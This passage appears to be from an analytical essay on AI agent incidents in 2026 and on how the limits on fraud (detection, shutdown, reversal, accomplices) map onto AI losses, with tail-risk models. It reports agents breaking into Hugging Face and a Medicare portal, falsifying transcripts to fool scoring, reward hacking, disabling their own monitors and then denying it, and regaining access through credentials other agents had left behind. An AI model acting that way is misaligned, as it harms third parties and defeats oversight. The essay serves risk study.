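The misbehaviour that led to the attack had begun 68 days before that alert, on 12 May, when an agent left the first unauthorised message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs wiped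 the message board and closed one of the agents' routes, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The episode resembles a fraud that survives an audit because the auditor corrects one false entry and looks no further.

The Medicare case was smaller, but it took longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

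OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept access. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and as the company responsible for the agent, it has an interest in reporting little damage.

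Neither organisation noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after searching through billions of test and training runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the event. The agency first read the message a day later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the public learned of the breach on 24 September. If the agent had done serious damage, that damage would have had almost three months to spread.

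Neither break-in has a documented dollar loss to include in a severity distribution. The response to the first was clearly expensive, though, and such costs count as value destroyed. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists, while OpenAI delayed some of its training runs. METR estimates that its six-day investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

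The known damage was also small compared with the access the agents had. They had administrator-level control of several computer clusters at Hugging Face and used it mainly to look for information about a test. An embezzler with the same access might have looked for something to sell. The damage was therefore small partly because of the agents' goal, and agents with a different goal could have done far more harm before anyone cut them off.

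### Light and heavy tails both fit

If AI misbehaviour regularly caused losses of billions of dollars, some would almost certainly have become public. None has so far, but this is consistent with either a light tail or a heavy tail whose extreme cases have not yet happened.

A short record can easily miss the cases that matter most. In the worked example of two fraud populations, the largest 0.1 percent of losses made up more than half of the expected total when α = 1.1. A random sample of 314 cases, the number of system failures in the MIT tracker, would have a 73 percent chance of containing none of these losses. When α = 3, losses that large would almost never occur, so a record without any would be unsurprising in either population.

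If all 314 cases had dollar figures, an analyst could still learn something about the tail from the moderately large losses, as researchers do with restatements and bank losses. Ordinal ratings and counts of news reports can't be used this way.

The AI record is also short for agents that can carry out break-ins like those of 2026. It covers a few months and a handful of well-documented cases, most of which people discovered late. The databases go back at least to 2016, but many of their entries concern chatbots, self-driving cars and recommendation systems that could not have carried out such break-ins. Hugging Face described the attack as different from anything it had handled before.

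## Which limits on fraud also apply to an AI system

Frauds stop growing when the money runs out, someone notices, an accomplice talks or a court closes the firm. Most of these limits have counterparts for AI systems, and some of those are stronger. The comparison is simplest for a single deployment, meaning one operator's use of an AI system with a given set of tools and permissions. A deployment may run one agent or thousands.

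### Money, computing power and access

Insolvency ends a fraud because the firm runs out of cash. An AI agent needs computing power, which someone has to pay for, and operators can cap how long it runs and how much it spends. These caps can end misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. The attack on Hugging Face slowed partly because many agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified, although caps may not have been what ended them.

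A spending cap limits only how much work an agent does, and an agent may do great damage with very little work. In April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds of computing, which costs almost nothing, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that it caused a 30-hour outage.

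An agent's access, meaning the systems, accounts and data it can reach, is therefore the closer counterpart to a firm's assets. An agent that can reach only one folder cannot delete a customer database, whatever it is trying to do. But an agent can raise its own limit by finding passwords or software flaws, much as a fraudster can raise the limit on a fraud by deceiving lenders. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

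An agent that obtained its own computing power could run without being limited by the operator's budget. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

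Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that industries such as nuclear power combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Comparable guarantees about an AI model's behaviour are hard to give, because developers train models instead of designing them part by part. Restricting a model's access doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do, but the restrictions themselves have to work. OpenAI's agents got past theirs by using previously unknown flaws.

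### Logs, monitors and people who notice

Auditors usually examine a sample of a firm's transactions and have to infer what its managers were thinking. The operator of an AI system can log every action an agent takes and the reasoning many models write out before acting. Investigators can search the logs with other AI models or rerun a copy of the model to see what it does, while a fraud examiner can do nothing comparable with a suspect. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unedited transcripts, and METR found reasoning in them that identified the attack as unethical and outside the agents' task.

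Logs raise the detection rate only if a person or program reads them in time. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning but did not run them on the evaluations that led to the attack. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This test may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two other incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

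Agents can also tamper with the records, as a bookkeeper might. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scoring, not human investigators, and made little effort to disguise their reasoning. An agent trying to deceive people might keep its plans out of the log.

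*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes two cases from October 2026. In the first, an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system, possibly because it had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

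A disabled monitor detects nothing, whatever the agent's reason for disabling it, but the reason affects how much harm to expect. An overzealous agent would disable monitors more or less regardless of what else it was doing. An agent trying to evade monitoring would disable them when it had something to hide, so the detection rate would be lowest in the most harmful cases.

Outsiders sometimes notice problems that a company's own staff have missed or kept quiet, as whistleblowers and journalists do with fraud. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers could find the posts because the wiki was public.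 Outsiders can't see a company's internal systems in the same way, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or uncaught.

### Accomplices

Some large frauds need accomplices, who could refuse or confess, although group frauds in the ACFE survey did not end sooner than those committed by one person. This limit may barely apply to an AI system, because copies of the same agent can do the accomplices' work.

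METR found that as the attack on Hugging Face grew, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Some agents recruited others, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued.

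Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. An AI system's potential accomplices can therefore object, but copies of one model tend to share the same faults, so their objections are a less independent check than those of human colleagues.

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested whether AI agents would help conceal a crime. In a simulation, an agent monitored messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee discovered fraud, confronted the chief executive and sent a message saying they were trapped and bleeding. The chief executive then asked the agent to delete the employee's messages. Rivasseau ran the test ten times on each of 16 models, and the agent complied in 105 of the 160 runs.

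Four of the models never deleted the evidence, and one of these, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Mistral Large, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 complied every time, after reasoning explicitly about the fraud or violence. Obeying a criminal is misuse rather than misbehaviour, and some of the models may have recognised the scenario as a test. But the results suggest that an operator who relies on one AI agent to report another's misconduct should choose the reporting model carefully.

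AI agents may still need people's help to cause some kinds of harm, such as harm that requires physical work or an in-person signature. Those people could refuse or raise the alarm if they realise what they are helping with.

### Switching an AI system off

Switching off an AI system is the counterpart to closing a firm. It can be much faster than bankruptcy, because an operator who controls the computers can stop an agent without getting a court order or consulting creditors. It can also happen before the damage is complete, whereas an insolvent firm has usually lost most of its money already.

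But the operator has to know what is running. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July 2026. Early on 20 July, staff shut down six software environments that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving that family of models had been shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another version of the model still in use.

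Stopping an agent also does not remove what it has created. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems, and used them to regain administrator access. A firm's trustee faces a similar problem if a dismissed executive's passwords still work.

Switching off a system can harm people who depend on it, which may make operators hesitate. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers an extreme case where the authorities would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something even worse.

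### Restoring what an AI system has changed

A bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover stolen money from whoever received it. The operator of an AI system may be able to reverse the damage it causes directly. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), the operator can always roll back an agent's internal state by deleting part of its working record, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world.

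Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 tools that AI agents can use, such as commands for editing files or sending messages. They judged that 333 of the tools change nothing, and they placed 115 of the other 203 (57 percent) in their least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. When one author re-rated 148 tools with help from an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest put the tool in a less reversible class. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

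Disclosure is the clearest case of irreversible harm. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it cannot make people forget a file that an agent has published. Stolen data is harder to recover than stolen money because returning one copy does not remove the others. Even a successful restoration can do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file to its earlier state erased edits that someone made after the agent's. A method that merged the two versions kept those edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, but left overlapping changes unresolved.

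PocketOS was lucky that its cloud provider, Railway, recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Customers who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

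Such a delay works even when damage happens too fast for anyone to intervene. Suppose people notice wrongful deletions after one day on average, with a constant detection rate. The chance that a deletion remains unnoticed for 48 hours is e^(−2), or about 14 percent, so a 48-hour delay would save the data in the other 86 percent of cases.

Few systems offer this protection more generally. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, found that the ability to reverse an agent's past decisions was the rarest capability it examined. The ability to undo outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

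### Withdrawing a model

A developer can also withdraw a model from all its users. OpenAI moved the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack into restricted storage and removed the other copies it could find. Withdrawal can't reduce the loss from an incident that has already ended, but it can prevent similar ones, so it mainly reduces the frequency of incidents rather than their severity.

This option largely disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, and the developer can't force them to install a corrected version. An operator can still switch off its own copy, so the limits on that deployment may be as strong as before. Publication also helps with inspection, since outside researchers can study the model without the developer's permission. But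 if they find a dangerous fault, nobody can remove it from every copy.

### Growth and detection rates for AI

Under the growth model for fraud, the tail index is α = λ/g, where λ is the detection rate and g is the growth rate. If damage doubles every T hours and people detect it after D hours on average, then λ = 1/D and g = ln 2/T, so

α = T/(D × ln 2) ≈ 1.44 × T/D.

The rough calculation from the ACFE survey gave an α of about 1 for fraud. There are no comparable measurements for AI, so the rates in this table are invented:

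| Damage doubles every | Detected after 1 hour on average | Detected after 1 day on average | Detected after 30 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | α = 242 | α = 10 | α = 0.34 |
| Day | α = 35 | α = 1.4 | α = 0.05 |
| Hour | α = 1.4 | α = 0.06 | α = 0.002 |

The tail can therefore be much lighter or much heavier than the tail for fraud. If damage doubles weekly and people find it within a day on average, α is about 10. About one incident in a thousand would then at least double, and the mean loss would be 11 percent above the starting loss.

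If damage doubles every hour and the detection rate stays the same, α is 0.06. Damage grows a millionfold in only 20 hours, so about 44 percent of incidents would exceed that unless something else stopped them. The cap on losses then matters far more than the shape of the tail. Suppose each incident starts with $100 of damage and the agent's access caps the loss at $100 million. The mean loss is then about $46 million, and halving the cap would nearly halve it.

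In most deployments, damage cannot double every hour for long, because there is soon little left to affect. The message board behind the Hugging Face attack illustrates this, although its membership is only a rough guide to damage. The board grew from one agent to more than 50 within a few hours, doubling roughly every hour. It then took about five days to reach 1,200, doubling about once a day, and part of that growth came from new agents that OpenAI launched.

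Speed can also make an agent easier to detect. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. Failed attempts leave traces. If an agent works ten times as fast and leaves ten times as many traces per hour, software that checks every trace might find it ten times sooner. Both λ and g would then rise tenfold, and α would stay the same. Human reviewers cannot speed up in this way. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours, which could easily fall between one working day and the next.

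Gaps in monitoring can matter more than the average detection time. Suppose damage doubles daily, and an operator finds 95 percent of incidents after an average of one hour and the other 5 percent after an average of 30 days. The two groups have tail indices of 35 and 0.05, so almost all the incidents that grow a thousandfold come from the poorly monitored 5 percent.

People also need time to respond after an alert. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A fixed delay does not change α, but it multiplies every loss by the growth in damage during the delay. Thirty minutes multiplies the loss by 1.41 if damage doubles every hour, and by 64 if it doubles every five minutes. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases, which would remove most of this delay but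 could interrupt legitimate work when an alert is wrong.

The formula does not apply to damage that happens all at once, such as the damage to the PocketOS database, because the loss does not grow while investigators look for the cause. Its size depends instead on what the agent could reach and what people could restore.

### Would an AI system escalate?

In Cheynel and colleagues' model, managers commit larger frauds as they learn that they can escape detection. Most AI models cannot learn this way while in use, because their weights stay fixed and each new run starts with no memory of earlier ones. Agents with lasting memory could, in principle, learn which actions went unnoticed, and even those without it can leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's agents did.

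Training provides a closer parallel. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the test to copy the original and received a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

The effect resembles a manager's growing boldness, but it does not depend on the model judging whether anyone is watching. Once developers notice the cheating, they may be able to reverse the effect more easily than an employer can reform a dishonest manager, since they can correct the scoring or return to an earlier version of the model.

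The agents also escalated during the evaluation, for a different reason. According to METR, they found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the result. They wrongly believed the software would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to remove the evidence. A manager who has used false accruals has a similar problem, because the first false entries require more.

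Repeated failure seems to explain the agents' escalation better than a lack of punishment does. In OpenAI's analysis, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident had never been solved by any of its models. Some agents tried riskier strategies as they put more reasoning effort into a task. If this is typical, giving agents an acceptable way to stop might slow escalation more than extra monitoring would.

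Simulations that Anthropic published in 2025 suggest that an AI agent without a record of minor offences could still commit a major one. In these simulations, which Rivasseau used as a model, some agents resorted to blackmail when they learned that the company planned to replace them. The scenarios were short and gave the agents little opportunity to escalate gradually, so they do not show how an agent would behave over months.

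The evidence from the Hugging Face attack also comes from unusually permissive conditions. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some tests. This lower frequency does not show how quickly damage would grow in the remaining cases.

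## Many AI copies failing together, and loss of control

Even if every operator capped the harm from its own deployment, AI losses could follow a different pattern from fraud losses for two reasons. Thousands of copies of one model could fail at once because they share a fault. An AI system could also disable the monitoring, shutdown and recovery measures that keep most losses small.

### One fault in 10,000 deployments

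Suppose 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that costs $1 million. The expected loss for the whole group is $1 million a year.

If the incidents are independent, the number N in a year roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1:

P(N = k) = e^(−1)/k!

There is a 37 percent chance of no incident and the same chance of exactly one. There is about a one in nine million chance that ten or more companies have an incident in the same year.

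Now suppose all the risk comes from one shared fault. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something triggers the fault and every deployment fails. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, but the only possible loss is $10 billion.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Standard deviation | $1 million | $100 million |
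| Chance of losing $10 million or more in a year | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of ten years without a loss | 1 in 22,000 | 99.9% |

The last row shows why a clean record can mislead. An analyst who assumed independence would treat ten years without a loss as 100,000 separate trials and conclude that the risk per deployment was well below 1 in 10,000. If the deployments share a fault, the same record amounts to only ten trials.

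Even a small shared risk can account for most of the chance of an extreme loss. If 99 percent of each deployment's risk is independent and 1 percent comes from a shared fault, the chance of losing $10 million or more in a year is about one in 900,000. The shared fault accounts for nearly all of that chance, which is ten times what it would be if all failures were independent.

The expected loss stays the same only if each failure costs the same whether or not others happen at the same time. Simultaneous failures could each cost more, because thousands of firms would compete for the same repair specialists. If each incident cost $3 million when all the deployments failed together, the expected loss would triple. But a developer that found the shared fault could correct it for every customer with one update.

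Copies of a model receive different inputs, so a shared fault won't normally appear in all of them at once unless they have a common trigger, such as a bad update, or one copy can influence the others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another through their message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that this let them pursue goals they could not have achieved alone. The case shows that a fault can spread between copies, but these agents were all working for one company, so it doesn't show that a fault can spread between copies working for different customers.

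### Whether different models make the same errors

Using models from several developers would seem an obvious protection against shared failures. When many institutions rely on the same model instead, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the formal argument about it to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which institutions with the same model make perfectly correlated errors. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

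Different models also tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

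The benefit of choosing a different supplier is less clear. In the first set, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same developer agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. A one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy increased agreement by over 5 points. In the second set, sharing a developer and sharing an underlying architecture each added about 7 points, and accuracy had a smaller effect. But in both sets, more accurate models agreed more on their errors, so using several suppliers may offer less protection as models improve.

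Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Part of this gap is harmless, because accurate rankings should all place weak applicants near the bottom.

The same study found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. An operator who uses a different model to monitor an AI agent could therefore miss errors that both models make.

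Nikhil Garg, who worked on that study, later helped to show how much such findings depend on the statistical baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that models may agree simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on

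0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent

of the questions. But suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, while each model gets 60 percent of the others right. They would then match on 76 percent of all questions, even if neither model's errors affected the other's once the difficulty was known.

When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. A second experiment complicates this result, because OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone but correlated when analysed with models from other developers. In a group of very similar models, a question that exposes a shared weakness looks like a question that is hard for everyone, which makes monoculture harder to measure the stronger it is.

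The choice of baseline matters less for estimating losses than for choosing a remedy. If an unfamiliar situation causes the models at a hospital and a power company to fail on the same day, both suffer a loss regardless of how a statistician explains the coincidence. But the explanation affects the remedy, because switching to another model helps only if that model can handle the situation.

None of these experiments can provide a correlation for the 10,000 deployments. They compare answers to identical questions, but real deployments rarely face the same problem at the same time, and a wrong test answer is very different from a harmful action.

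Some dependencies would remain even if the models' errors were unrelated. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that US critical infrastructure is coming to rely on AI from a handful of companies. AI systems in turn need electricity, water and telecommunications. If a power grid relied on AI to balance supply and demand, an AI failure could cut the power to data centres, and losing those data centres could make the grid harder to restore.

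### Shared causes of fraud

Frauds are not fully independent either. Stock market booms may be a more important shared cause than a shared auditor, since they give many managers a reason to inflate earnings at the same time. A weakness in Arthur Andersen's methods could have let many clients' frauds through at once, but its audits seem to have been no worse than its rivals'. Its collapse probably did more to expose frauds at the same time than to cause them.

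The known swings in the frequency of fraud are small compared with the swing in the AI example. Shared causes at most doubled the frequency between the best and worst years in Dyck and colleagues' estimates, while the shared fault in the example of 10,000 deployments raises the number of failures from none to 10,000. A bad auditor or a boom makes fraud easier or more tempting, but each manager still has to decide to commit it.

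### When the limits themselves fail

In a correlated failure, operators can usually still switch off their own copies. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Some researchers think this would be a separate regime, with losses that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller incidents.

In the growth model for fraud, the tail index α = λ/g assumes a constant detection rate, λ. If an AI system disabled the people or programs watching it, λ would drop to zero, and the damage would keep growing until it reached the cap.

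Suppose incidents cause at least $100,000 of damage, with α = 2. Without any change of regime, the mean loss is $200,000, and one incident in 100 trillion reaches $1 trillion. Now suppose that losses are capped at $1 trillion, and that an AI system that has done $100 million of damage has also gained enough access to prevent anyone from stopping it. One incident in a million reaches $100 million, and all of those go on to reach $1 trillion. This raises the mean loss by $1 million, to about $1.2 million.

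A record of 10,000 incidents would have a 99 percent chance of containing none that reached $100 million. The two distributions are identical below that amount, so even a perfect estimate of α from smaller incidents could not show whether the separate regime exists.

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, uses "dragon-kings" for extreme events that arise from a different mechanism than smaller events of the same type. They are much larger than the power law predicts because some process amplifies them but barely affects the smaller events. On the usual view of power laws, large and small events share a mechanism, so a great earthquake starts as a small one and keeps growing.

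One of Sornette's examples is a material under constant stress, in which small cracks give off bursts of sound whose energies follow a power law. When the material breaks, it releases many times more energy than the largest earlier burst. The distribution of the small bursts keeps roughly the same shape throughout the sample's life, so an engineer who studied only that distribution would have no warning of the break.

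Stock market crashes also connect dragon-kings with correlated failure. Sornette notes that the Nasdaq, an American stock index, fell by 10 percent in a day about once every four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once every 4 million years. Yet many crashes of that size or larger happened within a few decades, because during a crash one large fall makes another more likely. *Dragon-kings* (2012) describes a similar process in physical systems, whose parts can start to move together when the links between them grow stronger. More links between AI agents might have the same effect, although nobody has shown that the agents follow the same mathematics.

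These examples show that some systems have a separate regime, but not that AI does. Sornette found no dragon-kings in the daily movements of the Dow Jones index, and no single test can identify them in every system. He argues that dragon-kings are partly predictable, because systems often show signs of strain before they change regime. If that applies to AI, the useful warning signs would be changes in how well the limits work, while dollar losses from ordinary incidents might look normal.

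### Scales of loss of control

Loss of control has no agreed definition, which makes it harder to say where a separate regime would begin. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two influential definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which might already cover an agent that cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes such cases because it requires that people have no clear path to regaining control.

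They propose three degrees instead:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion. They base this figure on a threshold that the US government has used to identify national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can still contain it.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

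The two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 and the deletion of PocketOS's database would all count as deviations.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were specific enough for a cost estimate. Four of the 12 involved human extinction, two involved engineered pandemics and two involved failures of critical infrastructure. The estimated costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so even the lowest was about 20 times the threshold for a national-level event.

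This leaves a wide gap between the incidents that have happened and the scenarios that researchers describe. People who write about loss of control choose dramatic cases, so the gap is not evidence of a separate regime. The scenarios also can't show whether the most severe events would be the hardest to stop, because the researchers plotted severity against persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt) but used the same cost estimate for both.

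The paper also argues that society will probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, because AI systems will gain enough access and ability to cause one and nobody can rule out every malfunction that might set it off. That conclusion depends on how fast the yearly risk falls. A constant risk of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance over a century. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds 2 percent.

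Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a warning scale based more on an AI's behaviour than on the damage it causes. The scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 4 covers widespread incidents with measurable harm and strategic concealment. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people time to notice the intermediate levels.

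The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. It identifies five worrying kinds of behaviour in them, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The description of Level 4 mentions three or more such behaviours in a single case, so a higher rating is arguable. But the incidents were not widespread, and the scale does not make clear how many of a level's conditions must be met.

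### Perrier's threshold model

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect a sudden change of regime with a heavy tail. The model has a control parameter c, which might represent computing power or how independently an AI system acts. This parameter varies randomly and sometimes rises above a critical value c*. The system then jumps from a safe state, where the loss is zero, to a different state and causes a loss Y.

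Whether Y has a Pareto tail depends on how the loss changes beyond the threshold. Suppose first that it diverges near the threshold, so that it is largest when c has only just crossed:

Y = K/(c − c*)^s, where K and s are positive.

The loss then exceeds y only if c lies between c* and c* + η(y), where the offset η(y) is (K/y)^(1/s). The offset shrinks as y grows. If c has a probability density of about f just above the threshold, then for large y

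P(Y > y) ≈ f × (K/y)^(1/s).

This is a Pareto tail with α = 1/s. If s is 1 or more, the uncapped mean is infinite. The result doesn't depend on how likely c is to go far beyond the threshold.

Now suppose that the loss grows as c moves further past the threshold, so that Y = K(c − c*)^s. A loss above y requires c to exceed c* by at least (y/K)^(1/s), so the tail depends on how often c goes far past the threshold. Suppose that, among systems past the threshold, c − c* has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and that K = $1 million and s = 2. The chance of a loss above $100 million is then about 1 in 22,000, but losses above $10 billion practically never happen. For Y to have a Pareto tail, c must have one too.

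Perrier's theorem assumes an offset η(y) that shrinks to zero as the loss y grows, but the later steps use one that grows. For losses that diverge near the threshold c*, the theorem also requires c to be above c* + η(y), when it should be below. As written, the chance of a loss exceeding y would approach the entire chance of crossing the threshold as y increased, when it should fall to zero.

Choosing either version easily fixes the mathematics, but deciding which one describes AI is harder. Losses that diverge near the threshold would mean that systems barely past it do the most harm. That could happen if operators quickly switch off an obviously faulty system but overlook a slightly faulty one. If c measures capability, it seems more natural for harm to grow as c rises further past the threshold. Perrier offers no data to decide between the two versions and leaves open what c represents.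 A threshold can produce a Pareto tail in the model, but is not by itself a reason to expect one.

### The case for resilience

Other researchers doubt that AI systems could cause unlimited harm so suddenly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. They regard institutions as a source of stability that needs reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had already made resilience central to their approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

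Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of computer worms, which spread through networks and caused billions of dollars of damage. Developers responded by improving operating systems, testing software automatically, paying people to report flaws and distributing fixes faster, and societies did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had a large advantage for a time, and that governments have invested too little in resilience since.

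A small change to the growth model shows how resilience could work. Suppose that people repair damage at a rate r while it grows at a rate g, and count only the damage that remains. The net growth rate is g − r, so

α = λ/(g − r), if g is larger than r.

If λ equals g, α is 1 without repair and 2 if r is half of g. If detection fails completely, so that λ is zero, damage still reaches the cap when g is larger than r, but it doesn't grow when r is at least as large as g. The disagreement about loss of control is therefore partly about whether people could repair damage as fast as an AI system caused it, and whether the system could also disable the repairs.

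Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the incidents of 2026 support their "continuity hypothesis". The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies will need better ones as agents improve. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

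Their observation about badly hidden traces is subject to selection bias, because agents that hid their misbehaviour well would be missing from the record. The known cases would look clumsy even if many other agents had hidden theirs well. Slow adoption by organisations also limits break-ins less than it limits most other effects of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, and the same is presumably true of an agent that attacks without instructions.

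AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the wider position, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. It also denies that controlling AI systems would be enough without alignment (giving them the goals people intend). Resilience takes effort to maintain, whoever is right about speed. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace some of the workers who run critical infrastructure, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse a mistake.

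### Evidence that could decide between the two views

More small incidents would not settle the dispute, since both views predict them. Recording how well the limits worked in each incident would be more informative.

| Evidence | If institutions contain the harm | If loss of control is a separate regime |
|---|---|---|
| Time that serious misbehaviour stays hidden | Stays short as models improve | Grows as agents get better at concealment |
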